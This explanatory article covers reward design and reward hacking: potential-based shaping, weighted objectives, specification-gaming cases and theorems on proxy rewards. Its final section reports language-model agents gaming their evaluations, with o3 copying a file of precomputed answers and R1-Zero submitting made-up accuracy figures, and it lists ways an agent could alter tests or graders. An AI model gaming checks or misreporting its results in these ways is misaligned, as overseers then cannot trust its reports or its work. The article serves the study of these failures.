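Even a small added reward can change the best policy in the corridor of three cells. Suppose the designer adds 0.3 for every step to the right, including the step through the exit, and nothing for a step to the left. From B, an agent that leaves directly earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.47. An agent that shuttles between B and C forever earns 0.3 on every second step, which comes to 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the best policy is now never to leave.

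In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

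The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is:

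(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every later potential, so the sum telescopes. If the potential is 0 once the episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. (If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero.) This amount depends only on where the agent started, so it changes the return of every policy equally, and the best policy is still the best.

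Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. In fact, the whole ranking of policies stays the same. According to slides from Brown University, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so no other form of extra reward comes with a guarantee that holds in every environment. Without discounting, the condition requires the extra rewards to sum to zero around any cycle, which the cyclist's bonus did not do.

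In the corridor, the designer could use the values from the first section as potentials: 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B, 1 for C and 0 for the exit. A step from B to C earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step from B back to A earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Every correct step earns 0 and every wrong one immediately earns a negative reward, so the agent doesn't have to wait for value estimates to spread back from the exit. But these potentials are the solution to the problem, and a designer who doesn't have it must estimate it, for instance from the distance still to go. For a task in which an agent had to collect four flags in order before heading for the goal, Ng, Harada and Russell used a potential that rose with each flag.

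On larger problems the gains may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potentials barely sped up learning, although the results depended much less on how large the designer made each term. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but in many current systems the potential comes from value estimates or human feedback that change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of such methods and considers it unresolved how fast the shaping can change before learning becomes unstable.

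### What a collision costs the courier

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward, including its mistakes. Suppose a designer wants a courier robot to be quick and careful, and sets the reward at +10 for a delivery, −1 for every minute and −20 for every collision. A 5% risk of a collision then lowers the expected reward by 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as one extra minute.

Nobody chose that exchange rate. The designer may have settled on −20 because a collision seemed about twice as bad as a delivery was good. But suppose a safe route takes six minutes, and a route through a crowded lobby takes five but carries a 4% risk of a collision. The robot earns 4 on the safe route and 4.2 on average through the lobby, so it will go through the lobby every time. Over a thousand deliveries, it will save about 17 hours and hit a person or object about 40 times.

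A larger penalty keeps the robot out of the lobby, but it can also stop the robot from making deliveries at all. At −2,000, a 5% risk of collision lowers the expected reward by the equivalent of 100 minutes, so the robot avoids the lobby. However, a delivery by the safe route is still worth only 4, so a collision risk of one in 500 cancels it. If waiting at the base carries no penalty, a robot that faces any higher risk does best by never setting out. A beginner is especially likely to learn this because it collides often. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same worry about cars and suggests starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

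A weighted sum also gives a minute the same value whatever else is happening. The penalty per minute is the same for a late sandwich as for a late blood sample, and the penalty for a bump is the same against a cardboard box as against a child. The designer can split the terms further, with one penalty for boxes and another for people, but each split adds another weight. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones the choice of weights by keeping the reward as a vector with one component for each objective, as *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes. The designer can then see which trade-offs are available, but someone still has to pick one.

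If a vase stands on the corner of a corridor, the robot gets no penalty for breaking it, because no term in the reward mentions it. If cutting the corner saves three seconds, the robot gains 0.05 and breaks the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses such side effects. Knox and colleagues quote the paper as saying that leaving something out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, though the designer here did not mean to express indifference to the vase.

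The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the wet floor, the sleeping dog and the cable across the doorway could each have one too. For cases where a complete list is impossible, Amodei and co-authors proposed penalizing the agent's overall impact on its environment. This would cover things that nobody thought of, but also changes the task requires, such as opening a door. The designer therefore has to define "impact" so that it includes breaking the vase but not opening the door. Knox and colleagues warn that impact penalties can go wrong in the same way as shaping rewards, since they too discourage a kind of behaviour instead of measuring the outcome the designer cares about.

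### Why each extra part makes it harder

Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that a self-driving car's reward should cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. If the reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, the designer has to choose seven relative weights, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the importance of one term can depend on the level of another, the designer also has 28 pairs of terms to consider.

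The terms of a reward function can overlap. If a reward function for driving penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts the damage to the car from a collision twice. Dropping either penalty would leave something out, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty covers wear from rough driving. The designer would have to separate out the collision damage and count it once.

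The right weights also differ between people and places. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want somewhat different things from a car, and driving customs vary by region. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on autonomous driving, adds weather and road type to these factors. A weight chosen for dry motorways may be wrong for an icy street, which the designer may not have considered.

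Designers know much about driving that they couldn't write down. An experienced driver can watch two journeys and tell at once which was better, but would struggle to say by how many points. According to Knox and colleagues, people find it difficult to score behaviour consistently but sometimes easy to compare two examples. These researchers use such comparisons to test reward functions that others had already written.

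### Crashing or staying parked

Roy remarks that most researchers never have to write a reward for a new task, because they test their algorithms on benchmarks that come with one. Driving is an exception. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. At least 13 of the rewards contained shaping, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 rewards in detail, and none of the eight papers discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe.

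The simplest test Knox and colleagues use compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher total. This can happen when a reward accumulates with distance or speed and the penalty for crashing is smaller than the reward earned over half the journey.

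A further test asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Some probability p of arriving safely makes setting out exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p G(arrives) + (1 − p) G(crashes)

The courier robot's reward passes the first test but does badly on this one. Staying at the base earns 0, a safe six-minute delivery earns 4, and a crash after three minutes earns −23. Setting out and staying have the same expected reward when the probability p of a safe delivery is 23/27, so under this reward the robot should set out whenever the risk of a crash is below 4/27, or about 15%.

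Knox and colleagues converted the results for the nine driving rewards into kilometres per crash. Under even the strictest, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where crashes matter less, and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training, but a factor of 2,000 is too large for either to explain.

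Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at these numbers, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the terms until it drove acceptably. This catches the worst mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that tuning had removed them. But the procedure fits the reward to one algorithm, one length of training and whatever situations came up. If the agent is too weak to find a flaw in the reward, the designer won't see the flaw either. Knox and colleagues make an exception for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is, and the designer edits the reward only to reflect that.

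### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues studied how common trial and error is and how it affects the result. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used it to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 people, mostly doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning, design a reward function for a very small task.

The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from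 it, but 97% of participants added shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide learning.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy. That policy produced the intended behaviour for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being both was worst and got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. This ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 at every step, while an agent that sets off for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and getting −1 for each step back to the water.

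Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants thought this way, judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant who mentioned this also described the drinking trap aloud, yet submitted a reward function that caused it when the food was far away.

How well a reward worked also depended on the algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded one that did much better with some standard algorithm. In a separate experiment without people, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the same task with Q-learning. The rankings of these rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward's success under one group of settings is therefore weak evidence that it would train an agent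 well under others.

The study covers one toy task, and an hour is less than most designers would take. But the task had only four numbers to set and a single objective, which the experimenters had already put into words. Someone designing a reward for driving has neither advantage. Booth and colleagues think their results support inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the goal.

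### Asking for the objectives first

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose replacing tuning with a fixed procedure. The designer lists everything the task should achieve and repeatedly asks why each item matters until the answers stop changing. This turns "avoid traffic" into "minimise time" and "avoid tolls" into "minimise cost". The designer then finds a measurement for each objective and draws a graph of which measurements cause which. An algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that covers the rest, which removes much of the double counting.

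The last step is to find the weights by asking a person to compare hypothetical outcomes. For the courier robot, a question might be whether a collision is worse than 500 extra minutes. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining weights, so ten answers would narrow a range of 0 to 1,000 minutes to about one minute. For a reward with n terms, the number of questions grows only a little faster than n. The procedure never reaches a contradiction, because some weights remain possible whichever way the person answers each question. As a result, a careless early answer can exclude the right weights without any later answer revealing the mistake, a drawback that Shi and Knox's guarantee does not address.

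Their paper describes the method without testing it on people. Its examples show where judgement is still necessary. For "minimise collisions", they suggest measuring the car's peak acceleration or jerk. A hard stop that saves a cyclist would score badly, while a slow scrape along a row of parked cars would hardly register.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can do part of this work. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, hold a structured conversation and agree on a short list of measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the severity of restrictions and hospital capacity. The method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, collects judgments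 of which outcome is better, and fits the features' weights to those judgments.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Each simulation had two hidden "true" rewards, and they measured how closely the new reward's ranking of 500 sample trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They compared the method with direct prompting, in which a language model writes the whole reward. The model often did no better with an extremely detailed description of the objectives than with none. On one of the insulin tasks, with a realistic description, direct prompting scored 0.27 and the new method scored 0.85.

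The traffic results are the clearest evidence on goals with several parts. When the true reward was the average speed of all vehicles, direct prompting scored 0.94. When the reward balanced speed against safe distances, direct prompting fell to 0.27 and the new method scored about 0. The language models could write down a single objective, but neither method recovered this trade-off from a description.

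The preferences in these tests came from the hidden reward, in batches of 1,000 or 2,000, or from a language model given a description of the objectives, not from people. In real use, a person would have to write that description or make the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly compare invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

People often care about how an agent does a job as well as whether it finishes. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written instructions into two rewards, one for choosing the next subtask and one for how the agent carries it out. The first can depend on the previous subtask, so it can express a preferred order, which a reward based only on the current state and action cannot. Qian and colleagues report that agents trained this way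 completed their tasks and followed the instructions better than agents trained on a single reward. The designer still has to supply the instructions, the list of subtasks, a reward for the task itself and a signal that each subtask is done.

Generated rewards need testing, and Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *RHYVE* that the timing of the test matters. They copy a partly trained agent, train each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compare how often the copies succeed. While the agent is still weak, the ranking is unreliable because no copy reaches the situations in which the rewards differ. The choice is again between sparse and dense rewards, and they use both in turn. On a simulated robot-arm task with a cabinet, agents trained throughout on a reward faithful to the task reached an average peak success rate of 21.5% and ended at 2.2%. Agents that began with a dense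 reward and then switched peaked at 38.9% and ended at 16.3%.

With rewards from a language model, the same early switch raised peak success from 21% to 64% for one set of candidates, but only from 14.5% to 20.7% for another. Results varied widely between runs, and Wu and colleagues do not recommend one schedule for all cases. Their method also needs a separate measure of success to compare the copies. A designer can easily supply one for a cabinet, but writing one for a courier that should be quick, careful and considerate means settling the same trade-offs as writing the reward.

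## What optimisation does to an incomplete reward

A reward that leaves out a trade-off or weights it wrongly is a proxy reward, a stand-in that only partly matches the intended goal. Training on a proxy often works well, but it fails when the agent finds a way to score highly that defeats the intended goal. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts these cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the scoring rule is wrong and the designer has to change it. In the other, the rule is reasonable, but the agent bypasses the task through a bug or gap in the environment, which the designer has to fix.

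### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. OpenAI used CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, to test how well reinforcement learning handled racing games. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and used it as the reward.

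The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target as it reappeared, and never finished the race. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. A better learning algorithm would not have made the boat finish the race, because completing the course normally could not earn as many points.

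OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. The last approach could fail if leaving the road carries only a small penalty in those games, because the agent might then give it too little weight where the stakes are higher.

By 2020, researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 such cases. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's circles to badly designed reward shaping, since the points for targets were not potential-based. Other cases have different causes. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its designers misdescribed the final outcome by basing the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block upside down. A simulated robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid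 along the ground, which its simulator's faulty physics allowed. Another agent learned to grasp objects from people's judgements of what a camera showed. It learned to hover its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same search for unexpected solutions produced move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo. The rules of Go say exactly what winning is, so a surprising way to win is still a win. They also warn that a good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss. (Language models can fall into such loops too: in a text version of a boat race that Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it stepped back and forth between two cells.)

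### Ten units to divide

A proxy can be useful at first and harmful later, as in this small model. Suppose an agent can divide up to 10 units of effort between speed, x, and care, y. The true value of the result is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy reward is just x. The agent starts with 2 units on each and 6 units unused.

| Speed and care (x, y) | Proxy reward | True value |
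|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 |
| (5, 2) | 5 | 3.65 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

Until it reaches (8, 2), the agent is using spare effort, and the true value rises with the proxy. After that, each further unit of speed takes a unit of effort away from care. Moving the first unit from care to speed adds √9 − √8, or 0.17, to the true value and removes √2 − √1, or 0.41. The agent keeps going because the proxy doesn't measure the lost care. It never passes through the best division, (5, 5), which is worth 4.47.

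This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the model, speed tracks true value for the first six units. A designer who checked the agent during that time would see both numbers rising and might reasonably conclude that the proxy was sound.

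### Omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a general version of this model. A person's utility increases with each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources make it impossible to raise them all forever. The agent optimises a fixed proxy that includes fewer than L of these attributes and increases with each of those.

They first prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This is why care ends at 0 in the example above.

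That may not be a disaster. Because care cannot fall below 0, the agent ends with a true value of 3.16, higher than the 2.83 it started with. Suppose instead that care can fall as far as −50, that each unit below 0 lowers the true value by one point, and that the agent can add the units it takes from care to speed. The proxy then climbs to 60, at (60, −50), where the true value is √60 − 50, or about −42.

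The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be this large or larger. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxies. For example, if the true value were x + y, moving units from care to speed would leave the total unchanged, however far care fell.

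Ordinary diminishing returns can produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure, the system can raise both to 7.07 by reducing the other two to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

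Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is a strict form of the impact penalty, which requires the agent to leave the omitted attributes as they are. It has the same difficulty, because nobody has listed those attributes. With this remedy, the agent in the speed-and-care model would stop at (8, 2).

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At (8, 2), a little more care is worth about twice as much as the same amount of speed, so the person could start rewarding care instead. The agent would move back through (5, 5), where the person would have to stop it to keep it from continuing to (0, 10). In general, rewarding whichever attribute currently matters most improves the outcome at each stage, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. If the agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the safest choice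 in the model is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state in theory, but the person has to recognise what has become scarce, and the agent must not prevent them from changing its reward.

### Why nearly every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could ever be safe to optimise without limits. They define two reward functions as hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

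J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J is the expected return under each reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that increases the proxy return never decreases the true return. An unhackable proxy can still give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a room or never does. This allows eight policies, and the proxy and the true reward never rank any two of them in opposite orders.

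The proxy was safe for the eight policies, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, which earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward. Another policy cleans only the attic and earns 1 from both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and nearly halves the true reward.

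The general proof again relies on a policy's value being linear in how often it visits each pair of state and action. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, a small step in that space can raise the policy's value under one reward and lower it under the other. Stochastic policies allow such a step because their probabilities can change by any amount. As a result, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not prevent hacking, since there is still room for a small step.

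A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a designer could gradually turn the direction of the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point they tie, and the resulting reward differs from the true one without contradicting it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and in that case restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not avoid the problem.

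Policy-gradient training searches over stochastic policies, so the negative result applies to it. But the theorem shows only that a harmful step exists, not that training will take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they conflict only over a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot could earn such rewards by solving climate change, but training on dishes is very unlikely to find that behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to predict whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic.

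### Larger networks, sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what training does in practice. They used simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid, and wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of fault:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy has the right aims but the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
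- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures only part of the relevant area, such as the speed of traffic near a junction.

Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest. For five of the nine proxy rewards, the more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of these cases the drop was sudden, as agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. The researchers call this a phase transition.

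In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that were joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the far more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down. But the average commute became much longer, because the people on the slip road were stuck. Tests on the smaller agents would have given little warning of this.

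Factors other than network size also mattered. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were still positively correlated in the fully trained agents, so checking for correlation would not have exposed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Every detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

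The count of five depends on what the experimenters chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, so an agent that protected health with more insulin counted as a failure. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later ran an insulin simulation with cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward.

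Four of the nine proxies produced no such drop. One of them rewarded the Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's score, but larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points. An incomplete proxy can therefore be good enough when the skills it rewards also serve the intended goal.

### Stopping early

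In the speed-and-care model, a designer who stopped training at (8, 2) would keep all the benefit of the proxy and avoid the harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often such a peak occurs and how to stop in time. They generated small environments, such as grids and trees, drew pairs of random reward functions, and used mixtures of each pair as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, stronger optimisation eventually reduced the true reward, so a drop is neither rare nor inevitable. This figure does not measure how often real proxies fail, because they are not random mixtures.

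Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy roughly straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along the face. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, the straight part of the path raises both, and the true reward can fall only after the path turns. In the speed-and-care model, the limit of 10 units acts as a face, and the path turns by 45° at (8, 2).

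A stopping rule follows from this. When the path has turned by an angle φ away from the proxy's direction, the proxy return grows only cos φ times as fast per unit of distance. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy may be as large as θ, the true reward could be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ is less than sin θ. For θ = 30°, the designer should stop when the proxy's rate of improvement falls below half its maximum.

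In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ, and estimating θ well may require a way to measure the true reward.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that when a single setting controls the strength of optimisation, under fairly general conditions the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward would therefore have at most one peak to look for.

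### Staying near a trusted policy

Another option is to keep optimising but penalise the agent for moving too far from behaviour that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose proxies that track their goal in the behaviour the designers have in mind. Average speed reliably indicates short commutes when humans are driving, because they rarely stop on a slip road indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward in the situations visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending with less true reward than the base policy earns. By this definition, the speed-and-care agent is not hacking if (2, 2) is the base policy, although it has gone well past its peak.

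The main theorem guarantees a minimum change in true reward:

Δtrue ≥ (1/r) × ( Δproxy − √((1 − r²)χ²) )

Here Δ is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each situation. If the agent spends all its time in situations that made up a tenth of the base policy's time, χ² is 10 − 1 = 9. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 2, the true reward has improved by at least (2 − 1.8)/0.8, or 0.25. If those situations made up only a twentieth of the base policy's time, χ² is 19 and the bound is about −0.77, so the true reward may have fallen.

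Laidlaw and colleagues used the χ² term as a penalty during training. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in three of their simulations. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
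| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty turned a collapse into an improvement in all three tasks. The agent got more than 80% of the gain from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose a strength without these results.

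The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Penalising differences in the agent's actions, as developers usually do in RLHF, did not improve on the base policy for insulin dosing. A slightly smaller dose each time is a small change in action, but it can eventually take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty compares the situations the agent reaches, so it discourages these harmful outcomes.

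Later work relies less on one fixed proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy until its best policy is no worse than a reference policy.

### How the errors are distributed

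The danger of strong optimisation also depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. Suppose a designer scores a million candidate policies and picks from those with the highest scores. If the errors in the scores are modest and follow a bell curve, as true quality does, higher scores keep indicating better policies. But suppose one score in a thousand is too high by 100 points, while true quality varies by only a few points. The thousand candidates with the highest scores are then all ones whose scores were inflated, and on average they are no better than the rest.

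Statisticians call the second kind of error heavy-tailed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that optimisation tends to remain useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error. Earlier proofs assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They find that dependence does not change the kind of effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, but with heavy-tailed errors they construct a case in which optimising the proxy harms the goal.

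Even a small error in the reward can matter if the agent can exploit it repeatedly, as with the bonus that kept the agent shuttling in the corridor. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a slight reward for an intermediate state can likewise make staying there forever the best policy, even if the reward for the goal is far larger.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that some reward hacking is unavoidable whenever the designer's goal has more dimensions than the evaluation. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a similar problem in employment contracts in 1991, showing that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards those that are easy to measure. The 2026 paper extends this to AI agents that use tools, and proves that the share of relevant qualities an evaluation covers falls towards zero as the number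 of tools grows. The proof assumes that every combination of tools adds relevant qualities, while engineers can add only a limited number of checks for each tool. If many combinations raise no new concerns, or one check can cover many of them, coverage need not fall towards zero.

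## Language-model agents rewarded by tests and graders

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs programs to complete a task, and developers usually reward it for passing software tests. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose the tests for a sorting program consist of twenty lists. The agent would earn the full reward for a program that sorts correctly, but also for one that stores the sorted versions of those twenty lists and fails on any other list. Passing the tests is therefore only a proxy for working software.

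*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team produces such rewards on a large scale. The team takes a bug fix from a public code project, separates it from its tests, and restores the project to its faulty state. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the fixed one, but they can still give the wrong result on an agent's code, which usually differs from both. Some tests pass code that doesn't do the job, and others fail correct code, for instance because the expected output contains a typo that the task description doesn't mention.

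### How an agent can pass without doing the task

An agent with access to a computer has other options besides writing a program that only handles the test cases. It may be able to change the tests or the program that computes the score. It may find the answer in an accessible file or look up the original fix online. In a task with several steps, it may invent the result of a slow step and continue.

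*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives two examples of reward hacking. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to find certain records in a large log file, a task that takes about eight actions. It found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned and copied them, using only two actions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, which looked only for three numbers and a model file, and submitted plausible numbers with an empty model file. A separate recalculation on hidden data showed that the numbers were made up.

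In training, a shortcut that passes counts as a success. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times under GRPO, which compares the attempts within a group. Two attempts solve the task, two pass by a shortcut and four fail. All four passing attempts get an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces the shortcuts as strongly as the real solutions.

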